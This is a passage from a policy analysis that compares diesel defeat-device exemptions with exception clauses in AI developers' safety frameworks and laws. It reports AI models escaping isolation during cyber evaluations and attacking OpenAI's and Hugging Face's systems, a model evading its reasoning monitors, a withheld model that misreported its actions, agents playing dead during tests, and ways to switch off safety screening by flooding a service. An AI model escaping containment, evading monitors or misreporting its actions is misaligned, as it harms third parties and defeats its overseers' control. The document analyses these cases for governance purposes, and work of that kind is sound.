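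A court then considers the use the owner has had from the car and what it is still worth. If together they exceed the car's true value at the time of purchase, the court deducts the excess. Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 for a new car that should last 250,000 km, and a court sets the loss at 10%. The true value was €27,000, and each kilometre driven counts as 12 cents of use:

| Distance driven | Value of use | Assumed resale value | Excess over €27,000 | Compensation |
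|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | €12,000 | €14,000 | None | €3,000 |
| 150,000 km | €18,000 | €10,500 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| 200,000 km | €24,000 | €6,500 | €3,500 | None |

Delay therefore saves the manufacturer money, as long as the owner keeps driving. In February 2026 the higher regional court in Munich was still deciding a claim over a car first registered in September 2017 (OLG München, 2026). The car had covered 131,470 km, the parties still disagreed about the temperature range of its thermal window, and the KBA had issued no mandatory recall for it.

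Manufacturers have also used the KBA's leniency as a defence. Under the 2023 German ruling, a company is not negligent if it made an unavoidable mistake about the law, and it can try to show this by arguing that the KBA approved the device or would have approved it if asked. *Kein Schadensersatz wegen Verwendung eines Thermofensters* (2023), a Bavarian judgment, explained that the company must prove both that it was mistaken and that it could not have avoided the mistake. The argument is plausible for a carmaker, since the KBA was still defending Volkswagen's thermal window in 2025. But it would let a regulator's generous reading excuse the companies that benefited from it, and in August 2025 the Court of Justice held that an approval does not by itself free a manufacturer from liability.

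## Exception clauses in AI developers' safety commitments

AI developers mostly write their own exception clauses and decide for themselves when one applies, whereas legislators wrote the engine-protection exception and courts eventually decided what it meant. The developers' clauses appear in frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which risks from a developer's most capable models will trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable ones. By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have publicly used such a clause, although Anthropic had withheld evidence on grounds of confidentiality. OpenAI did not invoke an exception when it released a model that had crossed its highest danger threshold, because it judged its safeguards to be good enough.

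At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had such policies. An exception in the Seoul text let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to the Seoul promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies conditions for halting development as one of the features found across developers' policies.

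### The policies and laws in force

The most explicit exception clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appeared to be current in early December 2026. The framework covers capabilities that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. Its concern is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

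Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

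Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. The update added a set of earlier capability levels, at which the company starts to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025.

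A California law and an EU code now overlap with these policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a safety chapter that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit both. It overlaps only partly with the *Preparedness Framework*, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An exception in OpenAI's own policy can't release it from a legal duty. A breach of the *Preparedness Framework* may not break California law unless OpenAI also makes the same promise in the document it publishes for legal purposes.

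The table sets out OpenAI's clauses by what triggers them, with SB 53's rule on redactions for comparison.

| Trigger | Operative words | Who decides | Who is told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Chief executive or delegate | The public | None |
| Little added risk | Advisers consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" | Chief executive or delegate | The public, in a summary of the reasons for a major release | None |
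| Similarity to a model already below the High threshold | "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" | Safety Advisory Group, if it is unclear whether the policy applies | Nobody specified | None |
| Internal or research use | Misuse safeguards required "before external deployment" | Chief executive or delegate | Nobody outside the company | Until external release |
| Emergency or national security | No clause that lowers safeguards | – | – | – |
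| Confidentiality (OpenAI) | Disclosures "may be redacted or summarized where necessary" | Not specified | The public sees the edited version | None |
| Confidentiality (SB 53) | Redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The developer | The public, with a description of what is missing and why | Developer keeps the full text for five years |

### When a rival builds a dangerous model

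OpenAI's clause deals with a real problem. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon and rarely refuses to. A terrorist can then use that model instead of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions. The rival's release would allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards against biological misuse, but not its cyber safeguards.

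It first has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. Three conditions then apply:

- OpenAI must judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The duty to disclose the change publicly is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had changed its standard. The last condition gives less protection than it seems to, because if a rival has no safeguards, a company can stay ahead of it by doing very little. OpenAI also did not say what happens if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model. The clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards, or even to review the decision by a certain date.

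In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This made the entire framework conditional on competitors' behaviour, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only to the area in which a rival has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of comparable models uses them. That is true of protection against theft, for instance, because a thief can steal from the least secure company, but it is less true of safeguards that stop a company's own model from attacking somebody.

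SB 53 contains no rival-release exception. It doesn't need one, because it leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer.

### Claims of little added risk

A rival's release matters to these policies because it can reduce marginal risk, the extra risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. The same argument can apply without one if, say, a search engine or an older model already provides the dangerous information.

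OpenAI partly guards against this argument by measuring a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. A new model that gives an amateur much more help than those tools did can cross the High threshold even if competitors' models offer the same help. Without a fixed date, each new model would look harmless compared with the last one.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another available model could already do so, Meta could conclude that its own had not reached that threshold. Meta would then not have needed an exception, because the threshold already depended on what competitors' models could do.

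OpenAI also considers marginal risk in its ordinary release decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, and any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the three conditions in the rival-release clause applies at this stage. The group could accept slightly weaker protection for a new model partly because a competitor's is even weaker, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a standard. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so the comparison might appear there.

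### Models similar to one already judged safe

Developers release many variants of their models, and repeating months of safety work for a smaller, cheaper copy of a model that has already passed would be wasteful. OpenAI therefore applies its framework to a new or updated release only if the release could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. If a model fell short of the High threshold, versions that OpenAI makes by compressing it or training it further will ordinarily need no new safeguards, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have grown significantly.

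OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI may need tests to discover such increases. It does treat some changes as grounds for a new review even if the underlying model stays the same, such as letting customers train the model further or releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

The EU code has a stricter comparison. A developer may skip an independent external evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different risks, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and there must be no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk. The benchmark condition means the developer must run at least some tests before claiming the exemption. Those tests are a limited substitute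 for a full evaluation, since a model may score the same on a quick benchmark but behave differently when it has tools and several hours to work.

### Internal and research use

OpenAI requires protection against malicious users only before it releases a model externally. This is sensible because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach (unless they steal it, and OpenAI has separate security requirements for that). But a capable model can also cause harm inside the company. For a model at the High cyber threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in "large-scale internal deployment", though its policy gives no figure for "large-scale".

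Developers also need an exemption for testing. Researchers who want to know whether a model can break into computers have to use a version that doesn't refuse to try, and OpenAI's framework calls for one that almost never refuses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how, in 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

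OpenAI had good reason to reduce the safeguards, but it did not add enough other protection to compensate. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

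Other rules have begun to cover internal use. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries, which the public does not receive, are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

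### Emergencies and national security

OpenAI has no clause that lets it lower safeguards in an emergency or for national security. Its only emergency procedure is a "fast-track", which lets the Safety Advisory Group handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, but does not relax the standard.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an emergency exception. Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It promised to do so only in consultation with governments and to make its case publicly as far as possible. The current policy has no separate section on emergencies.

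SB 53 allows a developer to withhold information from its published documents on national security grounds, but not to abandon the safeguards it has promised.

### Confidentiality

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of how a model blocks requests about weapons would help people evade the block, and a description of a new training method could help competitors. OpenAI may redact or summarise its safety disclosures "such as to protect intellectual property or safety", and the words "such as" allow for other reasons. OpenAI does not promise to mark what it has removed or to show the full version to anyone outside the company.

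A developer that redacts a document covered by SB 53 must describe the kind of material it left out and justify the omission, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The EU code lets developers publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports, while the Commission's AI Office receives fuller ones.

Anthropic's policy covers redaction and external review in adjoining sections. The two belong together because a redaction is much less worrying if a competent outsider has read the redacted text and is free to say whether it changes the conclusion.

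### When a developer changes the rule instead

An exception leaves a rule in place and sets conditions for departing from it, while an amendment changes the rule itself. To amend a rule, a developer usually needs only to follow its own procedure. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's framework sets no notice period and does not require outside consultation. SB 53 adds a small constraint by requiring a developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

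Anthropic's treatment of competitors shows how much an amendment can change a safety commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reason given was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later, though Anthropic's did not include a promise to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's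 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the main commitment, which it described as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the main commitment. It also moved the discussion of competitors to an appendix and added an opening section of recommendations for the whole industry. *TIME* magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. In 2024, a reckless rival had been a possible reason for an exception to Anthropic's duty. On *TIME*'s account, the promise to delay no longer applies when a rival is ahead, so Anthropic needs no exception to continue.

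Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A company that expects to break a promise may well do better to rewrite it openly than to keep it and rely on a footnote. But the promise then restrains the company only while the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months.

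### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of Astra

OpenAI's rule for Critical cyber capability was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but a model called Astra reached it in August 2026, before the update.

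| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
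| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluation met the controls, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

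Whether this complied with the framework depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI could say that it had set out stricter controls as soon as it suspected Critical capability, and had stopped whatever did not meet them. It also had not yet formally rated the model Critical. A critic could answer that the published framework still contained no Critical standard, so the instruction to halt applied to everything. The critic's reading is more natural, because the rule requires a company to stop until it has worked out what would be safe. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the framework does not define where or in how much detail OpenAI must specify the standard.

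OpenAI reported that the pauses delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The release also depended on whether OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that combined very hard tasks with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

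OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI also said that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in its tests overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it relies more on the model's good behaviour and less on the company's ability to catch bad behaviour. Outsiders have no figure they can use to check the word "sufficiently".

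On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify such practices was in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release.

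### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Safety head Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions properly.

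This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release when its own tests go badly. OpenAI could have tried to argue that the model was similar to one it had already released, but it did not. The episode can't show what test results would have been good enough for release, since neither report gives a pass mark or connects the decision to a threshold in the published framework. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

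### Anthropic's threshold and the redacted evidence

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

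Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is cautious, because the company doesn't wait for proof. With this wording, the company also avoids conceding that its current models had already crossed the threshold. METR had published evidence on that question five days earlier. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

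The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic's threshold may not measure faster improvement on well-specified tasks. The public cannot easily tell. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. If the evidence reveals how to accelerate AI research, publishing it could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to control. The redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Because METR had access, the public at least knows from an outside evaluator that important evidence is missing and in which direction the August report erred.

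Anthropic's redaction is the clearest public use of an exception in 2026. OpenAI did not cite a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards in anything it published about Astra, and its policy would have required it to publicly acknowledge doing so. Developers don't have to disclose when they use the exceptions for similar models and internal use, so they may have used them many times without telling anyone.

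## How AI exception clauses could be stretched, and what would limit it

Most of the conditions that let the engine-protection exception grow also apply to AI developers' exception clauses, and some apply more strongly. A developer could stretch a clause without lying, just as a carmaker could rely on a real but avoidable need to protect its engines. Limits on when, how often and for how long a developer may use a clause would help, but they would not bind a developer that rewrites its policy or keeps its main promise vague.

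### Earlier comparisons with Dieselgate

Several papers on algorithms and AI draw comparisons with Volkswagen's test cheating. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) treats the affair as algorithmic regulation in reverse, because Volkswagen used algorithms to distort the measurement of its own emissions. *AI Deception* (2023) applies the label "cheating the safety test" to similar behaviour in AI systems. It describes an experiment in which researchers used a test to remove simulated agents that copied themselves too fast, and the agents learned to play dead during the test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, recalls the "technical-sounding explanations" that Volkswagen gave regulators. It warns that AI developers may find it easier to mislead regulators than Volkswagen did, because nobody understands well how the models work.

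The fullest comparison is in Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026). Ferrara defines an AI system as containing a defeat device if some difference in its input makes it behave differently in evaluation than in ordinary use, nobody has declared the change, and the change improves its evaluation score. One of Ferrara's examples is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that briefly ranked second on a public leaderboard in April 2025, although Meta had released a different version.

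Air temperature differs between a test laboratory and the road, so an undisclosed thermal window would arguably meet this definition. A disclosed window would not meet it, nor would an exception published in a developer's safety policy. Ferrara's test helps find hidden cheating, but the harder diesel cases concerned companies that admitted what their software did and called it lawful.

None of these works appears to discuss the engine-protection exception, and no published study seems to compare it with AI exception clauses. The comparison is therefore a new argument, based on the diesel record and the developers' own policies.

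Other researchers have looked for loopholes in those policies without drawing on the diesel cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted OpenAI's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that the framework requests some risk evaluations, demands none, and allows the chief executive to deploy dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

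Coggins and colleagues are right to separate what a policy permits from what it appears to promise, and the two differ most in exception clauses. But their standard is severe. They point out that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", and on that view no voluntary policy could require anything.

### Five conditions behind the diesel exception

| Condition | Carmakers before 2016 | AI developers | Match |
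|---|---|---|---|
| Judged their own need | Authorities rarely asked for a justification | Executives interpret and apply their own clauses | Stronger for AI |
| Held the data | Engine software and durability tests | Test results, monitoring records, internal use | Close, but outsiders can test released models |
| Did not have to disclose | Only a general question about EGR in the cold | Some uses have to be public, others can stay secret | Partial |
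| Faced no cap on use | None until the 2022 rulings | None | Close, but duration often matters more |
| Had rivals doing the same | Rivals made similar savings | A rival's conduct can trigger the clause | Stronger for AI |

A carmaker that judged its own need for an exemption was applying a law that someone else had written, whereas an AI developer writes the exception clause, interprets it and then relies on it. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when critics challenged OpenAI over its framework, the company called the wording "ambiguous". No independent body settles such disputes before a release.

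Anthropic has one internal check that weakens the comparison with the diesel exemptions. If the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models already pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the policy officer. The decision stays within the company's own governance, but it needs the agreement of more people, including some who do not run the business.

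Developers also hold most of the evidence. In a paper on auditing frontier AI, Brundage (2026) wrote that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. But anyone with an account can ask a released model for dangerous help and see whether it refuses, much as researchers could test a diesel car on the road. Users can't see whether a monitoring system was running at the time, or what staff do with unreleased models. A developer could therefore stretch an exception for monitoring or internal use for much longer than one that changed the model's refusals.

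Employees can see more than outsiders can. According to *Certified Safe*, an employee revealed the truth about Volkswagen in August 2015. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These promises are useful because 200 people are harder to keep quiet than a small calibration team.

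OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering safeguards because of a rival, which is more than European carmakers had to do. Anthropic's clause is much broader. The company promises either to keep safeguards as its risk reports describe them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the public could learn of a deviation six months late, or never if Anthropic did not think it noteworthy. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this condition does not cover temporary changes.

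This clause sets no condition for its use, whereas a carmaker at least had to claim that its engine was at risk. In Anthropic's defence, a risk report describes the safeguards currently in place, and a company that had to keep every detail unchanged would disclose fewer details.

No developer's clause caps how often it can be used. For some clauses, such a cap would do little, because a single use can last for years. A thermal window opens and closes with the weather, but a developer that relaxes its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model may never restore them. That would be the closest AI equivalent of a device that operates for most of the year.

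The match is strongest on competition. Carmakers cited industry practice in their defence, but the 2007 regulation did not allow them to excuse their emissions by citing a rival's. OpenAI's clause does allow it to lower safeguards because of a rival's conduct. Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models and block 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests. If A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, each may drop to just above 60%, provided it judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That judgement may well be correct while C's model is available, because anyone A refuses can go to C. But if C then improves to 90%, A and B will have the weakest safeguards, and C can cite them as a reason to lower its own again if it has the same clause.

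Developers face real commercial pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Whichever company was right about the risk, OpenAI accepted a delay that Anthropic did not. Model Republic cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would discard safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors funding billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate the loss. The evidence since then is more mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost, and no developer has publicly invoked an exception clause to lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct.

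### A worked example: "serious service disruption"

A developer might promise to have a second AI model screen every conversation for help with biological weapons, but add that it may relax the screening "where needed to prevent serious service disruption". This clause sounds reasonable, though no developer appears to have it.

If screening adds 20% to the computing needed for each conversation, the overhead OpenAI reported for its own monitoring, servers that can handle 100 conversations at once with screening can handle 120 without it. Turning screening off is most useful when servers are busiest.

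Staff can't meet to decide each time traffic rises, so an engineer has to turn "serious service disruption" into a number. Because servers slow down before they are full, the engineer sets screening to switch off when demand passes 90. Like the 15°C in a thermal window, this is a calibration choice. It is a sensible one because, at launch, demand reaches 90 only after equipment failures and on a few exceptionally busy days, for about nine hours a month.

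Then the service becomes popular, and the developer doesn't buy more servers:

| | At launch | Demand up 15% | Demand up 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night (8 hours) | 40 | 46 | 52 |
| Morning (4 hours) | 60 | 69 | 78 |
| Working day (8 hours) | 80 | 92 | 104 |
| Evening (4 hours) | 70 | 80.5 | 91 |
| Share of hours without screening | About 1% | 33% | 50% |
| Share of conversations without screening | About 2% | 43% | 62% |

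If demand grows by 15%, an ordinary working day meets the condition. If it grows by 30%, most conversations go unscreened. The developer has not changed the clause or the threshold, and nobody has lied. By this stage the need is real, because the servers cannot handle 104 conversations with screening on. But the developer created that need by putting off the purchase of new servers. The exception made this delay easy, because planners could treat 120 as the real capacity and save the cost of a 20% expansion.

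An exception that turns off screening when traffic is heavy is worse than a thermal window in one respect: people can exploit it deliberately, as no one could exploit a cold morning. Someone who wants help with a weapon can wait for a busy time, such as two in the afternoon, or flood the service with traffic to turn the screening off.

### The Court of Justice's tests applied to the clause

The Court of Justice would first ask whether there was an immediate risk. When demand is at 92, there isn't, because the servers still have room. The threshold of 90 is a safety margin, which an engineer may reasonably want without being able to show that it is needed. When demand is at 104, the risk is immediate because some users would get no answer.

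The risk must also create a specific hazard. For an AI service, the equivalent of danger on the road would be danger to the people who rely on it. A student who waits a minute for essay help is in no danger, but a patient might be if a hospital relied on the service for urgent cases. Even a real overload would therefore justify turning off the screening only for a small group of customers.

The developer would have most trouble showing that no other technical solution existed. It could limit free accounts, delay work that isn't urgent or rent more servers. It could also screen more cheaply by having a simple model scan everything and pass only suspicious content to a stronger one, as Anthropic outlined in October 2024. Anthropic also planned to run some checks separately from the conversation, so that users would not have to wait for them. The Court of Justice does not accept high cost as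 an excuse. Cockerill would take cost into account, but the clause would probably fail on her reading of "need" as well, because these methods are mainstream.

Whether a developer had an alternative to using the exception depends on the date at which a court looks for one. During an overload, the developer may have few options because new servers can't arrive in time, but six months earlier it had plenty. The Court of Justice looks at what was possible at type approval, before the manufacturer sells the car. The nearest equivalent for an AI service is the time when the developer planned its capacity. If the clause does not specify that date, a developer can plan badly and then invoke the exception in the emergency that results.

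The last test is whether the device operates for most of the year. The screening exception passes if it applies during 33% of hours. At 50%, it is borderline by time but fails if the court counts conversations, because 62% of them go unscreened. The test could therefore allow a developer to leave well over a third of conversations unscreened. That limit makes some sense for NOx, which does its harm through long exposure, but it is far too loose for a danger that a single conversation could cause.

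A redraft that takes these tests seriously might read:

> The developer may suspend screening only for hospitals and emergency services, and only if equipment fails unexpectedly, the remaining servers cannot support those customers with screening on, and it has already suspended service to all others. Growth in demand does not count as an equipment failure. The developer must store the unscreened conversations and screen them within 24 hours. Each suspension ends after two hours, and suspensions may not total more than ten hours in any 12 months. The developer must tell an outside reviewer within a day and prove that it met these conditions.

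The redraft allows ten hours a year, or about 0.1% of the time, whereas the original clause allowed nine hours a month at launch. The developer would need spare servers from the first day. The redraft still has gaps, since people can argue about what "unexpectedly" means, and late screening can identify a dangerous answer only after it has been sent.

### What the limits would cost

A strict trigger does the most to stop an ordinary condition from satisfying the clause, but it can also exclude emergencies nobody foresaw. Under the redraft, a developer whose screening system came under attack while its servers kept working would have to shut down the service or break its promise. Most users can tolerate an afternoon without a chatbot, so strictness does less harm here than in a car that might stall on a motorway. It could do great harm if hospitals depended on the service, or if engineers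 were using the model to stop a cyberattack.

Widening the ordinary clause to cover every emergency would make it easy to stretch again. A separate emergency clause would be safer. It could accept any cause but require a board member's approval and notice to a reviewer within hours, and each exception would end automatically after two days. Executives might still declare emergencies too readily, but there would be a record of who approved each one.

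A cap is easy to check because a reviewer can add up the logged hours without understanding the model. But the number is bound to be arbitrary. A developer that uses its ten hours in January has none left for a worse failure in December, and it may start treating any spare hours as an allowance. A cap on time alone also encourages deeper cuts over shorter periods, as the Vienna example showed for EGR, so the cap should also cover the number of conversations affected.

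It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof because it has the data. Carmakers' durability tests did not show what would have happened without the protection, so a developer should have to test its service with the safeguard on. This is fairly simple when the claimed reason is an overload, but much harder when it is a rival's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own commitments about competitors apply. A strict burden of proof could therefore make a rival-release clause almost unusable, but that may be acceptable given the downward spiral such a clause can start.

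It is also unclear what would count as proof. OpenAI wants developers to work towards safety cases, structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls them an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity. Demanding aviation-grade proof today would either halt a lot of useful work or produce long documents that prove little.

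Advance disclosure to an outside reviewer would copy the best feature of the American rules for cars. Anthropic already does part of this. Its external reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, must be shown almost everything in the risk report, and can criticise the company publicly if they don't reveal confidential details. But a review is compulsory only in some cases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one, which may stay private. A review is also required if the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. A heavily redacted report may now need a full public review, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, though it based this on future models. Reviewers also receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days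 to comment, so their verdict can arrive after the decision.

Review takes time and risks leaks, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet. A reviewer can also be too lenient, as the KBA was with Volkswagen's replacement software until a campaign group sued. Ferrara suggests that AI governance could borrow features of emissions enforcement, such as tests that compare behaviour inside and outside evaluations. Another is the right of third parties to sue, though a voluntary policy doesn't give them that right.

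Public logs would let outsiders notice when an exception was becoming routine. In the worked example, the monthly figure for unscreened conversations would have risen from 2% to 43%, and someone would have asked why. But attackers could use a detailed log to learn when the screening was off. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing monthly totals after a delay and giving the exact times only to the reviewer. The system should record each use automatically, because a developer that reports only "noteworthy" uses can leave out the ordinary ones that show an exception has grown.

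Expiry dates suit the rival-release clause best. Safeguards could return to their old level after 90 days unless the developer proved again that the rival's model was still available and unprotected. This would break the spiral between A, B and C, because A and B could no longer rely on a weakness that C had fixed. But renewals can become a formality, and customers who have built products on the relaxed version will press the developer to keep it.

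As another inexpensive measure, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) suggests that developers, infrastructure operators and regulators tell one another in advance what they would do if a given trigger fired. If A and B had to explain beforehand how they would respond to C, a regulator could foresee the spiral. The paper presents this as a start that does not depend on global agreement.

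A cap and an automatic log are probably the best limits to adopt first, because they take little effort and an outsider can check them without settling any scientific question. They would not prove that a use of the exception was justified, but they would have exposed the imaginary developer within months.

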